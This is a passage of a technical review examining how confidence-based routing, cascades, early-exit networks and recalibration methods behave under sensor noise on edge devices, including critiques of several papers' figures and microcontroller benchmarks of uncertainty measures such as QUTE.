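| Sequences that degrade gradually | 80–85% | 51–59% |

Noise made routing on CIFAR-10 images unreliable while the larger model, ResNet-18, was still useful. At the mildest noise level, ResNet-18 was right on 84% of the images and the small network on 67%. However, the deferral score fell from 0.686 to about 0.35 under noise, so confidence had become much worse at picking out the images to defer. Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor routing lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that the larger model could have recovered. Changing the threshold would not recover all of it, because a threshold can't correct how the scores rank the images.

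The size of that loss is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the gap between 84% and 67% as 27 points, but the gap is 17. Random deferral would give an accuracy between those two figures, yet the cascade's reported accuracy under noise never exceeds about 58%. Either the fixed threshold was far worse than chance at selecting images to defer, which is hard to reconcile with a positive score, or the numbers come from different measurements.

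On CIFAR-100 with severe noise, each of the two models was right on less than 10% of the images. Under the extended rule with a deferral cost of 0.1, the right threshold would therefore be zero or lower, and the device should never defer. But it shouldn't act on the edge model's answer either. It should take another reading or report a fault, which a rule that can only accept or defer doesn't allow.

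Mitra and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to the number of classes. That is plausible, but CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so comparing these datasets alone can't separate the two explanations.

### Gradual degradation can make a cascade look stable

The same researchers also tested sequences of 30 frames in which blur, snow, fog, brightness or noise changed gradually. The cascade deferred less as its accuracy fell. The deferral rate dropped from 50.5% on clean images to 34–39% on CIFAR-10, and from 78.7% to 59–62% on CIFAR-100. Because the threshold was fixed at 0.7, this means the small network's confidence exceeded it on more images, although the images were worse. The paper doesn't explain why. The average confidence of Ghanathe and Wilton's two-stack network also rose slightly under noise, so the effect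 isn't confined to this cascade.

The predictions also changed less often from one frame to the next. Under weather effects, this flip rate fell by 67% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100. An engineer who watched only the flip rate and the network traffic would think the system had become steadier and more efficient, when it was accepting more wrong answers. The size of the drop in flip rate is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define its clean baseline, and an unchanging picture should produce no flips. The drop in deferral doesn't depend on that baseline.

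For a camera whose lens slowly fogs up, a drop in the deferral rate is as much a warning sign as a rise. Neither proves a fault, since the scenes may have become easier or harder.

### The tenfold energy saving doesn't add up

Mitra and colleagues report that the cascade cut estimated carbon emissions tenfold on clean CIFAR-100 images, from 0.295 for ResNet-18 alone to 0.029. This seems inconsistent with a deferral rate of 78.7%. ResNet-18 has to process every deferred image, which would emit 0.232 (78.7% of 0.295) before counting the small network, so the cascade could save at most about 21%.

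Other entries in the same table are also inconsistent. The small network alone has emissions of 0.042, more than the cascade, even though the cascade runs that network on every image. ResNet-18 has emissions of 0.295 on CIFAR-100 but 0.0476 on CIFAR-10, although the images are the same size and the two versions of the network differ mainly in their last layer.

The smaller saving claimed for CIFAR-10, where the cascade reportedly needs 60% of ResNet-18's energy, has the same problem. The small network's emissions are 0.029, and running ResNet-18 on 50.5% of the images adds 0.024, for a total of 0.053. ResNet-18 alone emits less, at 0.0476. All these values are software estimates, and the researchers leave measurements on deployed hardware to future work. Until those measurements are made, the paper is useful evidence about routing but not about energy.

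### A crop cascade that deferred almost everything

Noise had the opposite effect in a cascade that checks maize for damage. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) used 23,804 smartphone photographs that Kenyan farmers had taken for an insurance scheme. If the cascade misses damage, a farmer with real losses gets no payout, while a false alarm only causes an unnecessary review, so the researchers wanted it to catch at least 95% of damaged crops.

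The edge model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If the probability is at least 0.5, the device defers to a second model, which decides whether the cause is drought or weeds. Otherwise, the device labels the crop healthy. Because the rule uses the probability of damage rather than the model's confidence in its answer, the device defers a photograph of an obviously ruined crop as readily as a doubtful one. Since 73.3% of the photographs show damage, the device would defer that share even if the edge model detected damage perfectly.

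| Input to the edge model | Deferral rate | Damaged crops caught | Healthy crops recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 85.6% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| Colour changes and blur | 91.2% | 98.7% | 29.5% |
| Sensor noise | 96.8% | 99.7% | 11.0% |

Sensor noise cut the share of photographs that skip the second model from 14.4% to 3.2%, which removes most of the saving in uses of that model. Even without noise, running both models on most photographs takes more computation than running the second model on all of them. Both use the MobileNetV3-Large network, the edge model at 224 by 224 pixels and the second at 256 by 256, so the edge model needs roughly three quarters as much computation as the second. The cascade can still reduce transmissions or reviews by an agronomist.

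Hagbe and colleagues call this a safe way to fail, because the device queries the second model instead of missing damage with high confidence. There are three reasons to doubt this.

The second model received clean photographs in this test, on the assumption that a server prepares its input separately. But if the phone's camera causes the noise, the server gets a noisy photograph too. In a separate test, the researchers also added sensor noise to the second model's input, and its F1 score for drought fell from 0.893 to 0.569. The deferral rate rose from 86.4% to 92.3%, but the share of damaged crops caught did not rise.

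The second model also has no "healthy" label. It classifies every crop as damaged by drought or weeds, so every healthy crop the device defers gets a false diagnosis. In the extended rule, the larger model's chance of being right about a healthy crop is therefore zero. Even with clean photographs, 526 of the 955 healthy crops in the test set (55%) got a false diagnosis this way. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduced that share to 31%, but the share of damaged crops caught fell to 93.2%, below the target.

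The cascade's tendency to label crops as damaged under sensor noise seems to come from the images and not from its design. Hagbe and colleagues also trained a single model without a cascade, and noise shifted its errors in the same direction. It caught 97.3% of damaged crops, up from 91.2% without noise, but recognised only 31.6% of healthy ones, down from 72.2%. A fault that made crops look healthy would lead the same cascade to miss damage, and those photographs would never reach the second model.

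### Early exits stop too soon or too late

An early-exit network makes a routing decision at each of its exits, so it has more chances to make both mistakes. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) gave VGG-16 and ResNet-56 networks six exits each and tested them on clean and corrupted CIFAR images. They say a network underthinks when it stops before the first exit that would have given the right answer, and overthinks when it passes a correct exit and stops at a later one that gives a wrong answer. Overthinking both wastes computation and reduces accuracy.

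Corruption increased both errors. An ideal rule, which knows the correct label and stops at the first exit to get it right, was about 10% more accurate on corrupted images than the last layer and used 40% less computation. Practical rules were only about 1% more accurate than the last layer. Some gap is unavoidable because a real device doesn't know the correct label, but corruption made the gap 5% wider than it was on clean images.

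Raising the threshold didn't close the gap because it reduced underthinking but increased overthinking. Mehra and colleagues trace both problems to poor calibration. On corrupted images, every exit had a larger calibration error than on clean ones, and later exits more often overturned correct answers from earlier ones. Training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image, reduced both underthinking and overthinking. Adjusting the networks' normalisation layers to the corrupted images improved accuracy but barely changed either.

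In a network split between a device and the cloud, unreliable confidence causes unnecessary transmissions or wrong answers. In *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2021) put three exits in a MobileNetV2 and sent an image's features to the cloud if no exit reached a confidence of 0.8. At most blur levels, exits trained only on clean images sent more to the cloud than exits trained on blurred ones. At the strongest blur, the clean-trained exits classified more images on the device than the blur-trained exits did, but got many more of them wrong.

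Pacheco and colleagues therefore stored separate exits for clean, blurred and noisy images, and used a small classifier to choose between them. With the matching exits, accuracy at the third exit stayed above 80% at every level of distortion. But the exits trained on blur did badly on noise, so the system depends on the classifier identifying the type of distortion correctly.

### Should each exit be calibrated?

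Overconfident exits can cause underthinking even when the input is not corrupted. In a test of the language model BERT-large on a yes-or-no task, *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) found that about 12% of examples had a probability above 0.7 for the wrong answer at the fourth of 24 layers, so a threshold of 0.7 would let them all exit there. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple photograph of a snake that left a vision transformer at the fifth layer with a confident wrong answer. Calibrating every exit seems the obvious remedy.

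Their solution replaces confidence with measured accuracy. For each exit, they record how often the network was right on validation images where it had similar confidence, and the network stops at an exit when that accuracy reaches a chosen target. One target works for all the exits, whereas searching for a separate confidence threshold at each of eight exits could mean testing 100 million combinations. The recorded accuracies come from clean images, so they could be too high under sensor noise.

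Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that calibrating each exit separately is the wrong goal. If no exit can classify an image correctly, a calibrated network gives it low confidence at every exit, so the network runs to the end and still gets it wrong. The best decision is to stop at the first exit. In their formulation, the network should stop if the current answer is right or if no later exit will be right.

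This is close to the extended routing rule, which also considers whether the next stage will do better. Calibration gives the probability that the current answer is right, but not the probability that later ones will be. Kubaty and colleagues also prove that if every exit gave the true probability of every class for every input, which is the strictest form of calibration, all the exits would produce identical outputs and the later ones would be useless.

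They trained a small correction network at each exit to predict whether stopping there is best, using the five largest probabilities from that exit and the same classes' probabilities at earlier exits. They used AUROC to measure how well each score separated images that should stop from those that should continue. The table shows the results for MSDNet, an image network designed for early exits, on clean CIFAR-100 images.

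| Exit rule | Accuracy at 25% of the computation | Accuracy at 50% | ECE | AUROC for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 71.38% | 75.01% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 71.92% | 75.30% | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Correction network | 73.27% | 75.66% | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the calibration error but raised accuracy by about half a point or less. The correction network left much of the calibration error but raised accuracy more. In another test, Kubaty and colleagues deliberately made a calibrated MSDNet overconfident, and it was more accurate than the calibrated version for the same amount of computation.

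The disagreement is partly about goals. Mofakhami and colleagues want an engineer to be able to choose an accuracy and get it, which requires knowing how often each exit is right. Kubaty and colleagues want the most accuracy for a given amount of computation, so it matters more to them whether further layers will help. Their results show that low ECE is a poor way to choose between early-exit networks, but not that overconfidence is harmless.

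Using their score for routing would be dangerous on a device that acts on its answers, because a high value can mean either that the answer is probably right or that it is probably wrong and more computation won't help. The device would need a separate estimate of correctness before acting. Sensor noise makes that estimate more important because it produces more images that no exit can classify.

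Kubaty and colleagues tested only standard, uncorrupted datasets, so nobody knows whether the correction networks would still recognise hopeless images when the camera fails. They also doubt that the method would work well in cascades, because the later models are often many times larger than the first, and predicting when such a model will fail may itself take a powerful model.

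## Does recalibrating the confidence score repair routing?

Recalibration adjusts confidence values so that they match measured accuracy. It can restore the accuracy an engineer intended for a routing threshold, but it does little to help a device tell its wrong answers from its right ones. If sensor noise gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, a correction needs information beyond the confidence score, such as a measurement of the noise, to put them back in order.

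### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. In the earlier example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.84. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the confidence falls but the answer stays the same.

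The engineer chooses $T$ by minimising the average of $-\log p$ for the true class over labelled validation examples. If the network produces these three logits for every validation example, and the leading class is correct 63% of the time, the second 23% and the third 14%, then the best choice is $T = 2$. The device has to store only one extra number, $T$.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function from confidence to accuracy that best fits the validation answers, without assuming a fixed formula. Suppose four equally large groups of answers, in order of rising confidence, have accuracies of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The third is lower than the second, so the method merges them and gives both a confidence of 0.65. This can correct more complicated errors than a single temperature, but a threshold can no longer separate the merged groups.

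### Recalibration puts the threshold back

With a deferral cost of 0.1, the basic routing rule accepts answers with at least a 90% chance of being correct. Said and Landsiedel (2025), in *EdgeBoost*, found that MobileNetV3-Small, a phone-sized network, was right only about half the time on CIFAR-100 when its confidence was 90%. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept many answers that the device should defer. Said and Landsiedel measured ECE before and after temperature scaling in several small networks, including three from the MCUNet family, which is designed for microcontrollers.

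| Network (parameters) | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (0.28 million) | CIFAR-100 | 0.110 | 0.020 |
| MobileNetV3-Small (2.5 million) | CIFAR-100 | 0.148 | 0.023 |
| MobileNetV3-Small (2.5 million) | ImageNet | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| MCUNet-in0 (0.75 million) | ImageNet | 0.004 | not needed |
| MCUNet-in2 (0.73 million) | ImageNet | 0.007 | not needed |
| MCUNet-in4 (1.73 million) | ImageNet | 0.037 | 0.014 |

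Two of the three microcontroller networks needed no correction. MobileNetV3-Small's calibration error was five times as high on CIFAR-100 (50,000 training images) as on ImageNet (1.28 million). This fits the idea that overconfidence depends on how much a network has memorised, not only on its size.

EdgeBoost is a cascade that uses the recalibrated edge model to decide which images to send to a server. On CIFAR-100 it matched the server model's 90% accuracy while sending 45% of the images. On ImageNet it had to send 73%. The reported drop in time per image on ImageNet, from 148 to 124 milliseconds, was calculated from published processing speeds and an assumed network delay of 50 milliseconds.

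Said and Landsiedel also report that recalibration raised the cascade's accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, but they compared the original and recalibrated versions at the same threshold, where the two defer different numbers of images. In their test without a server, for example, the edge model rejects uncertain answers. At a threshold of 0.3 on CIFAR-100, the recalibrated model rejected 25% of its answers and was right on 86% of the rest, while the original rejected 11% and was right on 78%. Raising the original model's threshold would also have made it reject more answers.

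Recalibration may have improved the selection a little as well. The edge model was right on 75% of all images, so by these figures about 58% of the recalibrated model's rejected answers were wrong, compared with about 49% of the original's. But the percentages are rounded, and only a comparison at equal rejection rates would show whether the selection improved.

Another test held the deferral rate equal. At 30% deferral on ImageNet, EdgeBoost reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for a rule based on the entropy of uncalibrated probabilities. EdgeBoost also uses a different score, the difference between the two largest probabilities, so recalibration may not explain the improvement. A small router network trained to decide which images to defer reached 76.8%. Across two edge models and three deferral rates, the router beat EdgeBoost in five of six comparisons, always by less than one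 percentage point.

The main benefit of recalibration is convenience, because the engineer can then calculate the threshold from the costs. When a low battery raises the cost of deferral from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold moves from 0.9 to 0.7 without a new search on labelled data. EdgeBoost's score is the difference between two probabilities, not the probability of being correct, so this method doesn't work directly for it.

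### The gap that recalibration leaves

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real accept-or-reject rules with an ideal one. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, and a rule accepts a share $c$ of its answers. The ideal rule accepts the right answers first, so the accuracy of the accepted answers is 1 as long as $c \le a$, and $a/c$ after that. A model with 80% accuracy could accept 80% of its answers without a mistake, or 90% of them with an accuracy of 89%. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is the ideal accuracy minus the real one. Rabanser and Papernot split it into five terms:

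$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

| Term | Source of the error | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ | The input doesn't determine the answer | A better sensor reading |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ | The model is too limited to learn the best rule | A larger or better-trained model |
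| $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ | The score places some unreliable answers above reliable ones | A score that uses more information |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ | The test set is finite | More labelled examples |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ | Training was imperfect, or the data have shifted | Better training, or adaptation to new conditions |

For routing, the important term is the ranking error. With $q$ again the probability that the model's answer is correct, let $A_c$ be the inputs that the rule accepts, and let $A_c^*$ be the same number of inputs with the highest $q$. Then

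$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\,q \mid A_c^*\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q \mid A_c\,]$$

The ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. A correction that keeps all the scores in the same order leaves $A_c$ unchanged for every $c$, so it cannot change this error.

The paper's formula for the approximation term has a flaw. In a task with classes 0 and 1, the term is zero whenever the model answers 1, even if that answer is wrong. If the true class is 1 with probability 0.1 for every input and the model always answers 1, the gap at a 10% acceptance rate is 0.9, but the Bayes, approximation and ranking terms add up to only 0.1, so the stated bound fails. The ranking argument still holds, because the gap is exactly the ranking error plus the difference (ideal accuracy minus $\mathbb{E}[q \mid A_c^*]$). That difference depends on the model's answers, so recalibration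 that leaves the answers unchanged cannot change it either.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. At $T = 1$ the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, and at $T = 3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428. Swaps can also happen without the finely matched logits that they argue are needed. For example, if at $T = 1$ one input has a confidence of 0.8 and a single rival class with 0.2, while another has a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.1 spread evenly over 99 classes, their confidences at $T = 1.25$ are 0.75 and 0.70.

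Their measurements are better evidence that swaps matter little in practice. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, gives the results for CIFAR-100. The gap in the table is an average over all acceptance rates, so 0.086 means that accepted answers were on average 8.6 percentage points less accurate than under the ideal rule. The ensemble averages five separately trained networks.

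| Network | ECE: original, scaled, ensemble | Gap: original, scaled, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.142, 0.008, 0.019 | 0.086, 0.085, 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.052, 0.045, 0.026 | 0.033, 0.033, 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.066, 0.050, 0.030 | 0.031, 0.032, 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed 94% of the small network's calibration error but only 1% of its gap. This network is the most like an edge model, with two convolutional layers and about 560,000 parameters, which would fit in a typical microcontroller's flash storage at 8 bits each. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the ensemble's smaller gap to better ranking, but averaging five networks also changes the answers, so some of the improvement may come from higher accuracy.

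The gap also widened as image quality fell. In Rabanser's CIFAR-10 results, it rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity of artificial corruption. Corrupted images contain less information, so part of this increase may remain whatever confidence score is used.

Rabanser and Papernot also check whether a better score is possible by training a small network to predict the model's errors from the model's internal features. If that network does no better than the model's own confidence, little ranking error remains. The network gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models it did better than the largest softmax probability, with or without temperature scaling. An engineer would have to repeat the test on noisy readings to learn whether the same is true under sensor noise.

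### When poor calibration seems to predict failed rejection

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) seems to contradict the ranking argument. It tested models that use health records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions a patient in intensive care has. The models pass their most uncertain cases to a doctor. AUROC here measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above patients without it. For the main model, MedFuse, AUROC was 0.739 on all patients but only 0.705 on the cases the model kept, averaged over different rejection thresholds.

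The researchers' explanation is poor calibration for the rarer class, patients who have the condition. MedFuse's overall ECE was 0.021, but it was 0.492 for patients with the condition and 0.089 for those without it. Conditions with a higher ECE among affected patients also had worse results after rejection. The same was true of two other model designs.

But a high ECE calculated only on affected patients mostly means that the model gives them low probabilities, which is a failure to separate the classes rather than miscalibration in the usual sense. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and a model gives every patient a probability of 0.1. The model is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish affected patients from unaffected ones. The true rate among affected patients is 100%, so the ECE calculated on them is 0.9. By the ranking argument, rejection should work poorly when a model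 gives affected patients low probabilities.

Temperature scaling lowered MedFuse's overall ECE slightly, to 0.020, and left its AUROC after rejection at 0.705. Giving the rare cases more weight during training raised that AUROC to 0.764 but more than doubled overall ECE, to 0.049. The researchers caution that the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

The fall in AUROC after rejection may also overstate the harm. The models reject the cases with the highest entropy, which peaks at a probability of 0.5. If a condition is rare and the models' probabilities stay below 0.5, the rejected patients are the ones at highest risk. Passing them to a doctor is sensible, but it leaves few affected patients among the accepted cases, which makes AUROC there low and unstable. An engineer whose device watches for rare faults should therefore count how many real faults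 it defers, as well as measuring its performance on the cases it keeps.

### Recalibration after a change of scanner

Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on clean images loses much of its benefit under strong artificial corruption. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) instead studied real changes in the images, training 420 models on eight tasks. In one task, the models learned from breast X-rays taken with one scanner and then classified images from others. Another used eye photographs from equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to phone cameras. The remaining tasks included tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new places. MobileNet was one of six designs they trained from scratch.

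Adding unrelated pictures to the calibration set was the most reliable way to improve a single model's calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, and labelled each one with equal probability for every class. Recalibration methods that used these photographs had the lowest calibration error under shift on all eight tasks. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data.

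On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on ordinary data. With temperature scaling, this happens because the same temperature applies to every input. Low confidence is better calibrated on the texture pictures, so fitting to them raises $T$, which lowers confidence on ordinary images too. Suppose a recalibrated model's confidence and accuracy are both 0.85 on its original scanner, but its confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy 0.68 on a new one. A higher temperature might reduce its confidence to 0.79 on the original scanner and 0.72 on the new one. The calibration error would then fall from 0.10 to 0.04 on the new scanner but rise from 0 to 0.06 on the original.

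Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models with every recalibration method tested. Temperature scaling worked best under shift when applied to each member before averaging. Adding textures often made the ensembles worse. An ensemble multiplies the computation, which is too much for many small devices.

Another option is to change how the model is trained, which adds no work on the device. Label smoothing trains it towards targets slightly below 1, and entropy regularisation penalises outputs that put nearly all the probability on one class. Among models without recalibration, using both gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

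Roschewitz and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score, but they didn't route any inputs. Their results are good evidence that a threshold can stay closer to its intended accuracy after a change of scanner. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression don't change the answers and barely reorder the scores, so adding textures to these methods is unlikely to make a device much better at choosing which images to defer.

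### Two kinds of reading and one correction

Any correction based on confidence alone can fail when a sensor is only sometimes noisy. Suppose a device receives 500 clean readings and 500 noisy ones. Its confidence is 0.8 on every clean reading, and 80% of those answers are correct. Its confidence is 0.9 on every noisy reading, but only 50% of those answers are correct. A non-decreasing correction has to give the noisy readings at least as much confidence as the clean ones. Isotonic regression would assign both groups a confidence of 0.65, the accuracy over all 1,000 readings. The score would then be perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because it would be the same for every reading.

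Let each wrong answer cost 1 and each deferral 0.3, and let the larger model always be right.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Readings deferred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Accept only confidence of at least 0.9 | 250 | 500 | 400 |
| Defer everything | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Accept clean readings, defer noisy ones | 100 | 500 | 250 |

A threshold on confidence can produce only the first three rules, and the best of them is to defer everything. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 makes routing worse, because the device then defers the clean readings and keeps the noisy ones. Temperature scaling could separate clean readings from noisy ones only if noise also changed how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other classes.

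If the device knows which readings are noisy, it can correct each group separately, keeping a score of 0.8 on clean readings and lowering 0.9 to 0.5 on noisy ones. AUROC rises from 0.34 (worse than chance) to 0.66, and a threshold of 0.7 now gives the cheapest rule in the table. The information about noise has to come from outside the confidence score. A camera could use its ISO and exposure time, and a wearable could use the share of missing samples.

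The noise measurement doesn't have to be perfect. If it misclassifies a share $e$ of each group, the total cost is $250 + 150e$, which is lower than the cost of deferring everything as long as $e$ is below one third. The advantage disappears if noise also hurts the larger model badly. If that model were right on only 60% of the noisy readings, deferring one would cost 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for accepting the on-device model's answer.

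The engineer also needs labelled readings at each noise level, including levels that may not occur until the device is in use. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) offer a partial solution in *Calibrated Selective Classification*. They leave the original model unchanged and train a second network, called a selector, which sees the input itself and rejects it if the model's confidence is likely to be wrong. They trained the selector on many artificially altered versions of the training data, then tested it on simulated and natural changes it hadn't seen, in image classification and in predicting lung cancer risk from scans. Calibration error on the accepted inputs was 18–25% lower than with standard methods such as rejecting low-confidence inputs.

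In the example above, an ideal selector would reject the noisy readings, because their confidence of 0.9 is far from their accuracy of 0.5. But it would accept a noisy reading with a confidence of 0.5 and a 50% chance of being right, because that confidence is accurate, so a device that acts on its answers would still need a threshold after the selector. On a microcontroller, a second network also has to share the first network's small memory.

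## Which uncertainty measures work within a microcontroller's limits?

An uncertainty measure on a microcontroller has to fit into the flash storage, working memory and time that the edge model leaves free. The largest softmax probability needs no extra resources, so any other measure has to improve on it by enough to justify the resources it uses. QUTE, which adds a few small output heads to one network, has the best-supported improvement at low overhead. It mainly helps a device detect that accuracy has dropped over many inputs. It helps less with deciding whether to accept a single answer, which routing requires, and hardly at all on spoken words.

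### Averaging several predictions

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. The device averages their probabilities, so disagreement lowers the confidence. For example, if one network gives a class a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.20, the average is 0.575. If noise causes every network to make the same mistake, the average stays high. The device must store and run each network separately.

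Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network but runs it several times per input. It switches off randomly chosen units on each pass, as dropout does during training, and averages the results. In *Tiny Deep Ensemble*, Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori cite a six-layer network that needed up to 94 passes. With 94 passes, a speech network that takes 161 milliseconds per pass would need about 15 seconds to classify a one-second clip. Jia and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common library for running networks on microcontrollers, doesn't support it.

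Dropout can also hurt very small networks, which have few units to spare. When Ghanathe and Wilton applied it to a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the F1 score fell from 0.910 to 0.886. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised ResNet-8's score from 0.834 to 0.867. They used only two passes for these networks, which is about as many as a microcontroller can run but too few for the method to perform at its best.

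Ahmed and colleagues reduce an ensemble's storage by sharing most of the weights among its members. The members differ only in their normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and hold about 1% of its parameters. In one version, the researchers train the whole network once, then retrain only the normalization layers for each new member.

The claim that the method needs a single pass holds only on chips that can process several copies of an input in parallel. Even there, the arithmetic grows with the number of ensemble members. A microcontroller would run the copies one after another, so five members would take about five times as long as one. Processing the copies as a batch would multiply the working memory needed for intermediate results.

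The evidence for this method is also indirect. MobileNetV2 with five members reached 93.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.05% for the single network. Prediction entropy rose more on rotated, noisy or unfamiliar images than with other ensembles. A larger average rise doesn't show that entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, and the researchers took no measurements on a microcontroller.

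An early-exit ensemble averages the outputs at several depths of one network, so it needs only one pass. But shallow layers make weak classifiers. In a version of ResNet-8 with simple exits, Ghanathe and Wilton measured accuracies of 60% and 71% at the two early exits and 84% at the end. The usual fix is to add large extra layers to the early exits, which added 397,000 parameters to this network, compared with 8,200 for QUTE.

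### How QUTE builds its ensemble

QUTE uses early exits only during training. For a network with $K$ early exits, the procedure has six steps:

1. Add $K$ output heads at the end of the network. Each has one small convolutional layer followed by a softmax output.
2. Add $K$ early exits at different depths, each containing a layer of the same shape as the one in its matching head.
3. Before each training batch, copy the weights of each early exit's layer into the matching head. The head then works on the network's final features, but with weights learned at a shallower depth.
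4. Train all the parts together, giving each head a different weight in the total loss so that the heads influence the shared network differently. The next copy overwrites whatever the head's convolutional layer has just learned.
5. For the last 10% of training, freeze the shared network and continue training the heads.
6. Delete the early exits and the network's original output, which tended to be overconfident. In use, the device averages the probabilities from the remaining heads.

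Each early exit receives less-processed features than the last layer, so the exits tend to make different mistakes. Copying their weights to the heads is meant to pass on some of that variety. Without the copying, all the heads could learn nearly the same function, and averaging their predictions would help little. When Ghanathe and Wilton left out this step, QUTE became 15% worse on average at detecting drops in accuracy.

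### Fitting the measures on two boards

Ghanathe and Wilton ran the methods on two STM32 microcontrollers. The larger has 2 MB of flash and 512 KB of working memory and draws about 285 milliwatts. The smaller has 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of working memory and draws about 25. The deep ensemble had two members and QUTE had two heads. These are the results on the smaller board:

| Method | Speech: flash and time | CIFAR-10: flash and time |
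|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 84.8 KB, 161 ms | 187.5 KB, 291 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 111.3 KB, 321 ms | 1.9 KB too large |
| Early-exit ensemble | 157.7 KB, 376 ms | 270 KB too large |
| QUTE | 93.0 KB, 173 ms | 201.0 KB, 298 ms |

QUTE took 8% longer than the plain network on speech and 2% longer on CIFAR-10. The early-exit ensemble makes only one pass, yet on speech it was slower than running two separate networks, because its extra layers took more time than the single pass saved. The number of passes alone is a poor predictor of running time.

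Two methods didn't fit on the smaller board. The early-exit ensemble exceeded the available memory by more than the board's entire flash, while the deep ensemble exceeded it by less than 1% and might well fit with a leaner build. Jia and colleagues, for example, cut their copy of TensorFlow Lite Micro from 122 KB to 32 KB by removing code that their network didn't use.

If a deep ensemble fitted on the smaller board, it would take about 580 milliseconds per image, roughly twice as long as QUTE. The extra time might still be worthwhile, because on the larger board, where everything fitted, the deep ensemble classified 88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for QUTE and 83% for the plain network.

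### Noticing that accuracy has dropped

A device can monitor its average confidence over the last 100 predictions, without labels, and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold. To test such alarms, Ghanathe and Wilton joined clean data to corrupted data and used labels to find the actual accuracy drops. They counted a drop when accuracy over 100 predictions was at least three standard deviations below its average on clean data, which is about 84% or lower for a speech network with 92% accuracy.

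The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises how well the alarms work across all thresholds. Precision is the share of alarms that coincide with real drops, and recall is the share of real drops that set off an alarm. The table also gives each score's AUROC for single answers, computed on clean and corrupted inputs together. G-ODIN detects unknown classes.

| Measure | AUPRC for drops: digits | AUPRC for drops: speech | AUROC for single answers: digits | AUROC: speech | AUROC: CIFAR-10 |
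|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| G-ODIN | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| QUTE | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

QUTE had the highest AUPRC on speech, 0.61, and tied for the highest on digits. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of windows with a real drop, which Ghanathe and Wilton don't report. If that share was about half, plain softmax's 0.52 on speech was barely better than guessing, and QUTE's 0.61 was a modest improvement.

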